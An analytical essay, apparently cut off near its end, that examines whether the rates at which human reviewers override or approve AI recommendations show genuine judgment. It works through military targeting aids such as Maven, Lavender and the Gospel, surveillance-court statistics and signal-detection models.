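# Override and rejection rates as evidence of human judgment over AI recommendations

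## What is an override rate, and what is it supposed to prove?

An override rate is the share of a machine's recommendations that the person who must approve them rejects or changes. Judges who see computed risk scores, doctors who get automated drug warnings and officers who receive lists of targets all have override rates. People often use the rate to judge whether the human is really deciding anything, because it is a single number and seems to measure disagreement directly.

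Suppose a machine recommends 1,000 targets for attack and a commander approves 990 of them. An outsider can't tell from those numbers whether she read every file and found ten bad ones, or clicked through them all and rejected ten for no particular reason.

The difference matters because governments offer human approval as the main safeguard on these systems. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the EU AI Act treats human oversight as a primary way to reduce risk and requires that overseers be able to reverse, override or disregard a system's output. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East, promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, opened a report with that quotation in July. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans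 can authenticate, critics warn* that by September witnesses were telling Congress that human approval may not be enough to secure control.

### The basic terms

A decision aid is a system that recommends an action or a classification which a person must accept, change or reject. The recommendation might be a building to strike, a "high risk" label on a defendant, or a warning about a drug. The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's software for targeting and command, is one such aid. Al-Monitor (2026) describes a demonstration in which Maven turned an observed threat into a targeting workflow, assessed the available weapons and aircraft, and gave a commander options.

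A reviewer overrides a recommendation by rejecting it outright or by modifying it, for example by choosing a smaller bomb or a later hour. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations she reviewed, and the approval rate is the share she accepted unchanged. If the commander approved 990 of 1,000 targets without changes, her override rate is 1% and her approval rate is 99%.

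### How the counting changes the figure

The best-documented example of how much such a figure can vary comes from a court that rules on government requests for surveillance, without any AI. For years the press reported that this court, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, approved over 99% of requests. Its presiding judge, Walton (2013), explained the figure to the Senate in his *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* and an earlier letter he enclosed with it. He wrote that the government normally sends the court a proposed application at least seven days ahead. A court lawyer looks for weaknesses, the judge forms a preliminary view, and staff pass that view back. The government can then add information, amend the request, ask for a hearing or drop the matter. The 99% counts only final applications, so it leaves out any request the government withdrew after learning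 that the judge would refuse it.

When the court began counting changes, it found that 24.4% of the matters submitted between July and September 2013 had involved substantive changes, either to the government's information or to the powers granted. The same judges could therefore report, for the same work, that they had intervened about 1% of the time or about a quarter of the time. The higher figure also depends on choices about what to count. It excludes typographical corrections, and Walton conceded that whether a change was "substantial", and whether the court alone had caused it, "can be a judgment call". He also pointed out that judges handling ordinary criminal wiretaps look even more compliant when only rejections are counted. From 2008 through 2012, they turned down five of 13,593 requests.

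Targeting staffs filter in much the same way, before the commander sees anything. In the usual sequence described by Defense One (2026), a commander asks for options, and an intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A specialist then matches targets to munitions, a lawyer advises on consequences, and planners turn the result into a war plan and eventually into orders. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual of US targeting doctrine, adds a validation step in which a board or similar body checks candidates against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Only targets that pass can be considered for the prioritised list that the commander approves. A count of the commander's decisions may therefore miss most of the rejections.

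Some overrides may not look like refusals. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a hypothetical targeting analyst who learns that the target is about to move and asks the decision aid to regenerate its options using only the assets already overhead. The officers who authorise the strike then weigh the new version, which has a larger blast radius. A log of final approvals would show one recommendation and one approval, even though the analyst had sent back the system's first answer.

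The opposite mistake is to count targets as refused when no one refused them. A draft target list can hold more targets than the force can attack in the period, so planners draw a "cut line" through it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff stress that this line reflects only an estimate of resources. An override rate calculated from the gap between the machine's output and the targets actually struck would therefore count targets dropped for lack of aircraft as human rejections.

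The approval rate also depends on how software counts cases that nobody opens. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, asked employers how hiring managers used automated scores for job applicants. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the lower-scoring candidates at all. Software might log each of those candidates as an approval of the machine's low score, which raises the approval rate. Or it might leave them out because no reviewer saw them, and the rate would then omit the cases where managers deferred to the machine most completely.

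An override rate also depends on what is counted as one decision. Under doctrine, the commander approves a list of targets, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that removing one seemingly isolated target can make the entire list ineffective. An officer who removes one target from a list of fifty may therefore have rejected one recommendation in fifty or changed the whole day's plan.

A hypothetical example shows how much room this leaves. The aid proposes 1,400 targets and the staff remove 400. The commander sees the other 1,000 in 20 daily lists of 50. She refuses ten targets, spread across six lists, and changes the weapon, timing or aimpoint for another 150.

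| What counts as an override | Out of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The commander's outright refusals | 1,000 targets she saw | 1% |
| Her refusals and her changes | 1,000 targets she saw | 16% |
| Her refusals and changes, plus the staff's removals | 1,400 targets the aid proposed | 40% |
| Lists from which she struck any target | 20 lists | 30% |
| Plans she refused | 1 plan | 0% |

All of these figures are accurate. The 16% is the right one for judging the commander herself, because it follows the definition above and counts every departure from the aid's advice as a share of everything she saw. The 40% is a reasonable figure for judging whether the headquarters as a whole resists its software's advice. Outsiders usually get a percentage without being told which of these it is.

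### What would count as judgment

Even after people agree on how to calculate an override rate, using it as evidence of judgment requires a definition of "judgment" that someone could check. A signature doesn't show judgment, and neither does time spent, since a person can stare at a screen for ten minutes and take nothing in.

Under a workable definition, an approval shows genuine judgment if it depended on the merits of the case, so that the reviewer would probably have refused or changed the recommendation had it been wrong. Rubber-stamping is approving a recommendation regardless of whether it is right. The qualifier "probably" is needed because no reviewer catches every error, which makes judgment a matter of degree.

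By this definition, a commander who refuses every hundredth target out of habit has an override rate of 1% but is exercising no judgment. A commander who exercises plenty of judgment might have a rate of zero because the aid happened to make no mistakes that month. Effort isn't enough to meet the definition either. Michael Santoro, a professor of management writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, doubts that an operator under extreme time pressure, "with no more information than the system itself possesses", can reliably correct individual decisions. If such an operator can't see an error, he will approve the target however conscientious he is, so his approval protects nobody.

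The definition also depends on how the reviewer would have responded if a right recommendation had been wrong, which is mostly hypothetical. A log of approvals does not record that response, but an experiment can. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) sketches experiments in which the organisers artificially vary whether the AI or the human is the better judge, then watch whether people still follow the advice.

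Laboratory measures have the same problem. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people working with AI advice. Eight reported an "agreement fraction", the percentage of decisions in which the person agreed with the AI, which is very nearly an approval rate. Eight reported a "switch fraction", the percentage in which the person changed an initial answer after seeing the advice. Raees and Papangelis conclude that neither measure shows whether people were right to rely on the AI, because neither separates correct advice from incorrect advice.

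Agreement is also ambiguous because the person may have reached the same conclusion alone. To deal with this, 20 of the 22 experiments had participants answer before seeing the advice. A commander who receives a finished recommendation gives no first answer, so her record shows less about whether the advice changed her answer than a laboratory volunteer's does.

Reviewers can err in two opposite directions, through automation bias or algorithm aversion. Automation bias is following an aid's advice when it is wrong, or failing to act on signs of trouble because the aid did not flag them. Keating (2026) describes both forms in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*. Algorithm aversion is rejecting an aid's advice when it is right. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), it can result from distrust left over from the machine's past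 errors or from people overestimating their own ability. Aversion raises the override rate, so a high rate does not prove good judgment either.

### Two readings of a low rate

Critics conclude from a rate near zero that the approval is empty. They reason that war produces bad information, so any system working from it will propose some wrong targets, and a person who was really checking would find more than a handful. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes the worry that approving targets could become "a mere formality". In an account carried by GZERO Media (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but came round to it and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little view of why the machine had flagged each target. He may have stopped checking, or he may have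 come round because the suggestions kept turning out to be good.

Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, takes the criticism further in *The Triage Trap* (2026). He describes software that surfaces one "best" target and filters out the competing hypotheses before anyone approves anything, so the commander's task shrinks from choosing among options to approving the only one on the screen. He distinguishes this from automation bias, in which the person can see the alternatives but gives them too little weight. His argument makes an override rate hard to interpret, because the commander could examine that one target scrupulously, approve it on its merits, and never learn that a better course existed. Talbert also notes that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, approval becomes the default. In that case, the override rate partly measures the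 interface's design.

Defenders see the same low rate as a sign of success. If the aid is accurate and the staff competent, few bad targets should reach the commander, and she should have little to refuse. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* supports this view by describing a procedure in which analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it, and commanders decide. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points to the people who validate the AI's labels and concludes that Maven can speed up targeting with no loss of rigour or quality of judgment. Both papers describe who checks the AI's work but not how many errors those people catch. They do explain how the rate could be very low even when everyone is reviewing attentively.

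In his Modern War Institute essay, Santoro argues that last-minute overrides are the least reliable way to correct a targeting system's errors. He thinks people exercise judgment more effectively when they design the system, set the balance between missed threats and harm to civilians, and watch for signs that the system as a whole is going wrong. On this view, a commander who almost never overrides the system is no cause for alarm, but her low override rate is not very reassuring either, because it provides little evidence of whether the people responsible for that other work did it.

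This kind of disagreement can last for years, as it has over the surveillance court. When Walton's letter came out, KBIA (2013) reported that the judges were using the 24.4% figure to show that they were no rubber stamp. It also observed that the letter described court staff meeting government lawyers as often as two or three times a week, which could support a charge that the court worked too closely with the government. The argument was still going in March 2026, after more than twelve years of statistics, when MLex (2026) reported that Judge Boasberg, who had served on the court, rejected the "rubber stamp" label and said that about 20% of applications need changes before approval.

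The commander's 990 approvals will not settle the argument either, because the override rate does not measure how many of the 1,000 targets were wrong. Critics assume that a fair number were, while defenders assume that hardly any were.

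## Why does the rate mean little without the aid's error rate?

The commander's record omits the aid's error rate, which is the share of its recommendations that are wrong by some stated standard. Her override rate depends on that error rate, her detection rate (the share of wrong recommendations she overrides) and her false-rejection rate (the share of right ones she overrides). A reader can calculate the override rate exactly from these three rates but cannot recover them from the override rate alone.

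### One equation with three unknowns

Call the aid's error rate e, the detection rate d, the false-rejection rate f and the override rate r. A recommendation is wrong with probability e, and the reviewer then overrides it with probability d, so caught errors make up e × d of everything she sees. A recommendation is right with probability 1 − e, and she then overrides it with probability f. Adding the two kinds of override gives

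r = e·d + (1 − e)·f

Suppose an aid gets 5% of its recommendations wrong, and a reviewer overrides 80% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, she overrides 40 of the 50 wrong ones and 19 of the 950 right ones. That makes 59 overrides, a rate of 5.9%.

Epidemiologists use the same equation because medical tests also miss some sick patients and flag some healthy ones. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, point out that the equation has three unknowns and the share of positive tests provides only one piece of information. Yet they cite a review of 69 prevalence studies, none of which estimated the true prevalence or indicated its test's accuracy. Laliberté, Joseph and Gold (2015), in *A Bayesian Approach to Latent Class Modeling*, similarly criticize researchers who drew schizophrenia figures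 from Quebec's health-insurance records as if the recorded diagnoses were perfectly accurate.

The ambiguity can be enormous. Here are two headquarters that each review 10,000 recommendations:

| | Accurate aid, careful reviewer | Poor aid, careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Aid's error rate | 1% | 10% |
| Detection rate | 95% | 5% |
| False-rejection rate | 0% | 0.5% |
| Errors caught | 95 | 50 |
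| Right recommendations refused | 0 | 45 |
| Override rate | 0.95% | 0.95% |
| Missed errors | 5 | 950 |

Both headquarters would report the same override rate of 0.95%, but the careless reviewer let through 95 errors per 1,000 recommendations, 190 times as many as the careful reviewer's 0.5.

In these terms, a rubber-stamper is someone whose detection rate, d, equals her false-rejection rate, f. The aid's error rate then drops out of the equation and r equals f, so her override rate would be the same with an excellent aid or a terrible one. Researchers who use language models to grade other models' answers face the same problem. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that a grader that marks every answer correct will report 100% accuracy whatever the true figure is.

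Good results don't show that a person is exercising judgment either, because someone who approves everything from an aid that is right 99% of the time will also be right 99% of the time. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) calls the equivalent score on a workplace test the "AI floor", the success rate of a candidate who just submits the AI's output.

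When an aid rarely errs, most of a reviewer's overrides may be mistaken, even if she is good at spotting errors. Lewis and Torgerson describe an English farm where a skin test for tuberculosis flagged one of 118 cattle, which implies that just under 1% of the herd was infected. A follow-up blood test catches 91% of infected animals and wrongly flags only 3.5% of healthy ones. Yet an animal that tests positive on it has only a 20% chance of being infected, because there are so many more healthy animals to flag by mistake. Similarly, if an aid errs 1% of the time, a reviewer who catches 91% of its errors and wrongly overrides 3.5% of its correct recommendations would be mistaken in about four out of five of her overrides.

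### What follows once the error rate is available

The override rate is more useful when the aid's error rate is known. The commander in the earlier example overrode ten of 1,000 targets. If 5% of the aid's recommendations were wrong, it recommended 50 wrong targets. Even if all ten of her overrides were correct, she approved at least 40 wrong targets and caught at most 20% of the aid's errors.

If the rejection rate r is below the aid's error rate e, then at least e − r of all recommendations were wrong and approved. If r is above e, then at least r − e were right and rejected. Caught errors equal r minus wrongful rejections, and missed errors equal e minus caught errors, so missed errors minus wrongful rejections always equals e − r. Both bounds follow because neither missed errors nor wrongful rejections can be negative.

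The bounds hold only if the error rate counts every kind of mistake the overrides were meant to fix. In the earlier example that counted changes of weapon, timing and aimpoint, the commander's override rate was 16%. If the aid's error rate were 1% by the same standard, she would have wrongly overridden at least 150 recommendations. But if the 1% covers only misidentified targets, that conclusion doesn't follow, because some of her overrides may have corrected the timing of a strike on the right target.

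When r and e are equal, the bounds give no information about the reviewer's judgment. If an aid errs 1% of the time and a reviewer rejects 1% of its recommendations at random, the two rates match, but she misses 99% of the errors. Matching rates therefore don't show that a reviewer is doing well. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a proposal for supervising AI in software security, lists "override rate versus measured machine error rate" as one indicator of a reviewer's vigilance. The proposal sensibly pairs it with the rate at which the reviewer catches planted errors, a test that someone rejecting at random would fail.

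Independent reviewers usually estimate the aid's error rate, e, by auditing a sample of cases. A developer's test figure may not hold where the aid is used. Lewis and Torgerson warn that a test's accuracy depends on the population being tested, and they advise "considerable caution" with manufacturers' estimates. Establishing a very low error rate also requires auditing many cases. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies a standard formula for this to AI-drafted documents. By that formula, 500 audited cases with no errors show only that the error rate is below about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 cases with no errors.

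### How suspicious is a long run of approvals?

Suppose a commander approves 500 recommendations in a row without changing any. Someone who approves everything would certainly produce that record. The chance that an attentive reviewer would also produce it depends on how often the aid is wrong.

Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of the aid's errors and never rejects a good recommendation. If the aid's error rate is e, she overrides any given recommendation with probability 0.9e, so the chance that she overrides nothing in 500 cases is (1 − 0.9e)⁵⁰⁰.

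| Aid's error rate | Expected errors in 500 cases | Chance that the attentive reviewer overrides nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 64% |
| 1% | 5 | 1.1% |
| 5% | 25 | about 1 in 10 billion |

If the aid's error rate is 0.1%, the perfect run of approvals is only weak evidence of rubber-stamping. An observer who initially thought rubber-stamping and attentive review were equally likely should raise the probability of rubber-stamping from 50% to about 61%. With an error rate of 1%, the same observer should raise it to 99%. With an error rate of 5%, rubber-stamping is almost certain on these assumptions.

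Ghanem writes that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". This is right for a long record and a fallible aid, but too strong as a universal rule. With 500 cases and an error rate of 0.1%, it would misclassify nearly two out of three attentive reviewers, because they would have no errors to override.

The calculation rests on two assumptions that bias its result in opposite directions. The first is that an attentive reviewer never refuses a good recommendation, but real reviewers sometimes do. If the attentive reviewer wrongly refuses 0.5% of good recommendations, then even with the 0.1% aid her chance of refusing nothing falls from 64% to about 5%. A record with no wrong refusals can therefore be more suspicious than one with no caught errors.

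Second, the calculation treats the 500 cases as independent, but errors often occur in batches. One outdated database could make a whole list of buildings wrong. Suppose the 500 targets came from 20 sources, each source had a 5% chance of being bad throughout, and the reviewer had a 90% chance of spotting a bad source. She would then have about a 40% chance of overriding nothing, instead of one in 10 billion. Anyone who cites a long run of approvals as evidence against a reviewer needs to know how many independent chances she had to find an error.

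### How often should two honest judges disagree?

Another way to judge whether an override rate is too low is to ask how often the reviewer would have disagreed with the aid if she had never seen its answer.

Suppose that, in a choice between two options, the aid is right 90% of the time and the human 85%, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right (0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5%) or both are wrong (0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%), which is 78% of the time, so they should disagree 22% of the time. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used this formula to test whether people and image-recognition networks make the same mistakes. An override rate of 1%, far below 22%, looks like strong evidence that the reviewer is giving up her own opinion.

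The benchmark falls if the reviewer and the aid tend to be wrong about the same cases, as they often will be. If the aid misreads a blurry photograph, the officer may misread it too. If the aid is 90% accurate and the reviewer 85%, their errors overlap most when the reviewer is wrong about every case the aid gets wrong. They would then disagree only 5% of the time. Shared evidence can therefore explain a drop from 22% to 5%, but not to 1% unless the reviewer is more accurate than the calculation assumed.

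The actual overlap between human and AI errors varies by task. Geirhos and colleagues found that people and networks made the same mistakes little more often than chance would predict. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found considerably more overlap when people and language models judged 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of the items and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. If their errors had been independent, exactly one side would have been right on about 46% of items, but the actual figure was 28%. Shi and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.41 between human and model errors (0 would mean no relationship). With the 90% and 85% accuracies above, a correlation of that size would cut the expected disagreement from 22% to about 13%.

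These figures describe people who answered alone. In a separate condition, Shi and colleagues showed raters a shortlist of the model's candidate answers. On the questions the model got wrong, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, although they caution that the comparison doesn't prove the assistance caused the drop. Like the assisted raters, a commander who reads the recommendation before forming her own judgment may disagree with it less often than if she had judged alone.

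A low override rate can mean that the aid is accurate or that the reviewer is inattentive. If the reviewer and the aid rely on the same evidence, it can also mean that the reviewer reads carefully but makes the same mistakes as the aid. Ghanem gives the formula, which engineers first worked out for backup software. The share of cases in which an error occurs and the reviewer misses it is the average error rate times the average miss rate, plus the covariance between the two rates (a measure of how far they rise and fall together).

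To see the size of that last term, suppose that half of all targets are easy and half are hard. The aid errs on 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones. The reviewer misses 10% of errors on easy targets and 50% on hard ones. Averaged across the two types, the aid errs 10% of the time and she misses 30% of errors, so multiplying the averages gives 30 missed errors per 1,000 targets. The correct number is 46, because most of the aid's errors are on hard targets, where she is more likely to miss them. A training exercise with errors spread evenly over easy and hard targets would put her detection rate at 70%, but she catches only 54% of the errors the aid actually makes.

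### Telling discernment from caution

The detection and false-rejection rates are more informative together, because a reviewer who rejects every recommendation catches every error, and one who accepts every recommendation makes no false rejections. Signal detection theory treats the ability to tell good from bad as separate from the willingness to reject. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

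In the theory, each recommendation makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Wrong recommendations look more suspicious on average, but some good targets look odd and some bad ones look fine. Sensitivity is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong recommendations and the average for correct ones, measured in standard deviations. (Textbooks write it as d′, which is unrelated to the d in the equation above.) The threshold is the level of suspicion at which she refuses. Training, better information or more time may raise her sensitivity, while an order to "be more careful" may only lower her threshold.

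The table below shows a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 and an aid that errs 5% of the time. Only her threshold changes from row to row, except in the last row, which describes someone with no sensitivity.

| When she refuses | Detection rate | False-rejection rate | Override rate | Missed errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a faint doubt | 93% | 31% | 34% | 3 |
| At a moderate doubt | 84% | 16% | 19% | 8 |
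| At a strong doubt | 50% | 2.3% | 4.7% | 25 |
| Only at an overwhelming doubt | 16% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 42 |
| At random, with no discernment | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 48 |

The same reviewer can have an override rate of 34% or 0.9%, depending on how much doubt they require before overriding. A reviewer who acts on strong doubts can also have the same override rate as one who overrides at random, while the random one misses almost twice as many errors. Only sensitivity measures how well a reviewer tells correct recommendations from wrong ones, because moving the threshold trades missed errors for mistaken overrides without improving that ability.

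This also means that an override rate can rise for bad reasons. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that check other models' work, distinguishes two ways a long display of reasoning might affect the checker. A convincing display could make errors harder to see, which would lower sensitivity. Or a longer list of steps could give the checker more to doubt, so that it rejects more sound work without catching more errors. In the second case, overrides would rise while discernment stayed the same.

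Sensitivity alone doesn't make an approval meaningful. The reviewer who rejects only when her doubt is overwhelming has real discernment, but she approves 84% of the aid's errors, so her approvals don't meet the earlier definition of judgment.

### When agreeing is the best policy

A reviewer who knows that the aid is better than she is may have good reason to follow it even when she disagrees, so a low detection rate may not be a failing.

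If an aid is right 90% of the time and a human reviewer is right 85% of the time, with independent errors, they disagree in 22% of cases. The aid is right in 13.5% of all cases and the reviewer in 8.5%, so the aid is right in 61% of their disagreements. The final decisions are right 85% of the time if she overrides at every disagreement and 90% of the time if she never overrides. A reviewer who cares only about accuracy, and whose evidence is a plain yes or no, therefore does best by approving every recommendation. Even if she studied every file closely, her override rate would be zero, the same as that of a reviewer who approved everything without reading it.

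Some evidence suggests that people defer too little. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analysed 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from a language model. The help raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, but they gave the model's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models in the study, would have done better alone than the people it helped.

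The argument for total deference is weaker when human evidence varies in strength, as it usually does. A commander may have a slight hunch about one target and a phone call from a trusted source about another. An aid that is right 90% of the time gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of its recommendation, so she should override it when her own evidence against it is stronger than 9 to 1. If the strength of her evidence follows a bell curve and she would be right 85% of the time alone, she would override about 6.5% of recommendations, catch nearly half the aid's errors and raise accuracy from 90% to about 93%.

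The same officer, with the same eyesight and the same aid, could therefore have three quite different records:

| Policy | Override rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Override at every disagreement | 22% | 85% |
| Never override | 0% | 90% |
| Override only when her own evidence is stronger than the aid's | 6.5% | 93% |

Kong and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their model, a perfectly rational person with an AI's help is always at least as accurate as the better of the two alone, and more accurate unless the AI's evidence already contains everything she knows. That exception applies to the operator in Santoro's essay, who has no more information than the system and so does best to defer to it. Kong and colleagues also show how shared evidence can mislead someone who doesn't notice it. If the officer and the software both relied on the same informant, her agreement wrongly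 feels like a second confirmation.

Choosing when to override is hard, and an override rate doesn't show whether a reviewer chose well. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) start with how often a person sides with the AI when the two disagree, and compare her results with those of an ideal decision-maker. They split her shortfall into the loss from siding with the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from siding with it in the wrong cases. Two commanders who each side with the AI in 80% of disagreements have the same loss of the first kind, but one may have chosen well which recommendations to override and the other badly. Measuring either loss requires a record of each commander's answer before she saw the AI's, which an approval log lacks.

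In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) used signal detection theory to model an operator who must authorise a weapon system's attacks. They defined the human's contribution as the share of uncertainty about the final decision that remained once they knew how the machine had classified the object. They assumed that the operator was perfectly rational, knew how good the machine was and had her own separate evidence. Her contribution fell below 20% when the machine's sensitivity was more than double hers, and was close to zero when it was more than triple. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop "can be misleading and futile".

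Saving time can also justify deference. Lijo models a worker who checks AI drafts, where finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it loses 600 minutes later. Checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Below that point, a rational worker stops checking, so her override rate is zero. This approach is reasonable for memos but transfers badly to air strikes, because the break-even error rate falls as mistakes become more harmful. If a missed error did as much harm as losing 100,000 minutes, checking would remain worthwhile until fewer than one in 20,000 drafts contained an error.

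### What changes when one mistake is worse than the other

The case for approving everything assumed that a wrong approval and a wrong rejection are equally bad. For a commander they rarely are. A wrong approval may kill a family, while a wrong rejection may only mean waiting a day for better information. (It can also mean that a rocket crew gets to fire, so the cost of refusing isn't always small.)

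Suppose a wrong approval does 19 times as much harm as a wrong rejection, and let p be the chance that the recommendation is wrong. The expected harm is 19p from approving and 1 − p from rejecting. These are equal when p is 1/20, so the reviewer should reject whenever the chance of error exceeds 5%. If both mistakes were equally harmful, the cut-off would be 50%.

This reverses the advice to the 85%-accurate reviewer. When she disagrees with the aid, there is a 39% chance that the aid is wrong. If she has only a yes-or-no opinion and the two kinds of error are equally bad, she should approve, because 39% is under 50%. If a wrong approval is 19 times as bad as a wrong rejection, she should refuse every time they disagree, because 39% is far over 5%. When they agree, the chance that both are wrong is only about 2%, so she can approve. Her ideal override rate rises from 0% to 22%, although neither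 her accuracy nor the aid's has changed. The advice flips once a wrong approval is only about 1.6 times as bad as a wrong rejection.

Douer and Meyer found a similar effect in their weapons model. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's contribution was under 10% if both used similar thresholds, but between 40% and 50% if the thresholds differed by more than a factor of ten. They might differ that much if the designers and the operator put very different values on civilian lives. A low override rate may therefore mean that the commander accepts the trade-off built into the software, and an outsider who thinks too many civilians are dying may really be objecting to that trade-off.

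At the extreme, a commander has no evidence of her own. If the aid errs 10% of the time and a wrong approval is as bad as a wrong refusal, she should approve everything. If a wrong approval is 19 times as bad, she should refuse everything, and her headquarters should stop using the aid. Her override rate would be 0% in the first case and 100% in the second, though she couldn't tell a good target from a bad one in either.

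## What do the reports from Gaza say about approvals?

Applying this arithmetic to a real commander requires numbers that militaries do not release. No military is known to have published an override rate for machine-recommended targets. The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) published a long account of its targeting procedures in June 2024 and updated it in October 2026. The account describes who must examine a target and who must approve it, but it includes no count of the targets that reviewers approved, refused or later found to be wrong.

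Outsiders have relied instead on what Israeli officers told journalists about how long they looked at each target during the war in Gaza, what they checked, and how often they thought the software was wrong. These details are a poor substitute for an override rate. They also concern two different systems and come from only some of the people who helped decide on each strike.

### Lavender and the Gospel

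In *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and its sister site Local Call, Yuval Abraham reported that the Lavender software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be an active militant. The software learned the habits of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and looked for other people with similar habits. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation gives examples of what could raise a score, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phone numbers. Officers chose a cut-off, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.

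The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) mainly suggests physical targets, such as buildings, tunnels and rockets, while Lavender marks people. IEMed (2025), the yearbook of a Mediterranean policy institute, makes the same distinction. The distinction is less clear in practice. The Post describes the Gospel as an umbrella system that takes in estimates from other algorithms, and the army often bombed people in their homes after Lavender had marked them.

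The best-known figures, 20 seconds of review and 90% accuracy, are both about Lavender. There is plenty of information about how many targets the Gospel produces. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that it produced 100 a day. But neither investigation gives the Gospel's error rate, so nobody outside the military can work out how many of its suggestions a careful reviewer should have refused.

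### What the officers described

Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers, all anonymous, who had served in the war and worked with these tools. By their account, Lavender began as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and concluded that it had marked 90% of them correctly. The army then let officers adopt its output without examining the raw intelligence or asking why it had marked someone. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people.

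The 20-second figure comes from one of the six sources, a senior officer whom Abraham calls B. He said he spent about that long on each target, handled dozens a day, and checked only that the target was a man, because the militant groups' armed wings have no women. Listening to the person's voice was enough for this check. He described himself as having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Someone still had to assess the expected civilian deaths before a strike.

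The report of a sex check has broader support than the 20-second figure. Abraham attributes it to his sources generally, and a person familiar with the work told the Post that at certain times it was the only corroboration required. In the +972 Magazine podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham said he wants at least three sources for a claim that rests on testimony alone. But both outlets keep their sources anonymous, so readers can't rule out that some of the same people spoke to both.

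The Post describes more varied vetting. In the early days, about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock, and vetting a recommendation from either system took from three minutes to five hours. A rule had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to back up a Lavender prediction. Two people said the military cut this to one at the start of the war, and a soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any such intelligence. Another source thought that halving the work was acceptable in wartime and objected only that "they sometimes cut all the work".

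The officers disagree about how long the loosest period lasted. One, E., told Abraham that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two. Others said the sweeping approval of Lavender's lists came about two weeks in, roughly when E. thought the bombing had stopped. Abraham later said that checking the target's sex was the only supervision for "many, many months". Depending on who is right, 20-second approvals could have been a brief episode or the routine for much of the war.

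None of these people could see the whole process. B. knew what he did with a file, but he may not have known how often a lawyer or commander later rejected his targets. A former senior official told the Post that reports to senior leaders didn't show whether a finding came from a human analyst or an algorithm. A commander who relied on such reports couldn't have calculated how often she overrode the machine, because she didn't know which recommendations came from it.

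### The Israeli reply

The IDF says it is "completely false" that these systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them in breach of international law. It says the Gospel only suggests where an analyst should look, Lavender is a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and neither tool can be the sole basis for identifying a target. The IDF also says that an analyst must examine each target independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike.

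An earlier statement, printed in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), went further and denied that the military uses AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This is hard to believe. Three people familiar with Lavender described its scores to the Post. Abraham also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre explained how his unit ranked people by their likeness to known militants and set a threshold for attack. (He did not name the system.)

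The IDF's claims about procedure are more plausible, and they don't necessarily contradict the officers. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) suggests that the military was describing how its process is supposed to work, while the officers were describing what people did under pressure. It also notes that the IDF never explicitly denied the 20-second figure. The IDF's statement mostly describes its rules, and a rule that analysts "must" examine targets independently doesn't show that they did so in October 2023.

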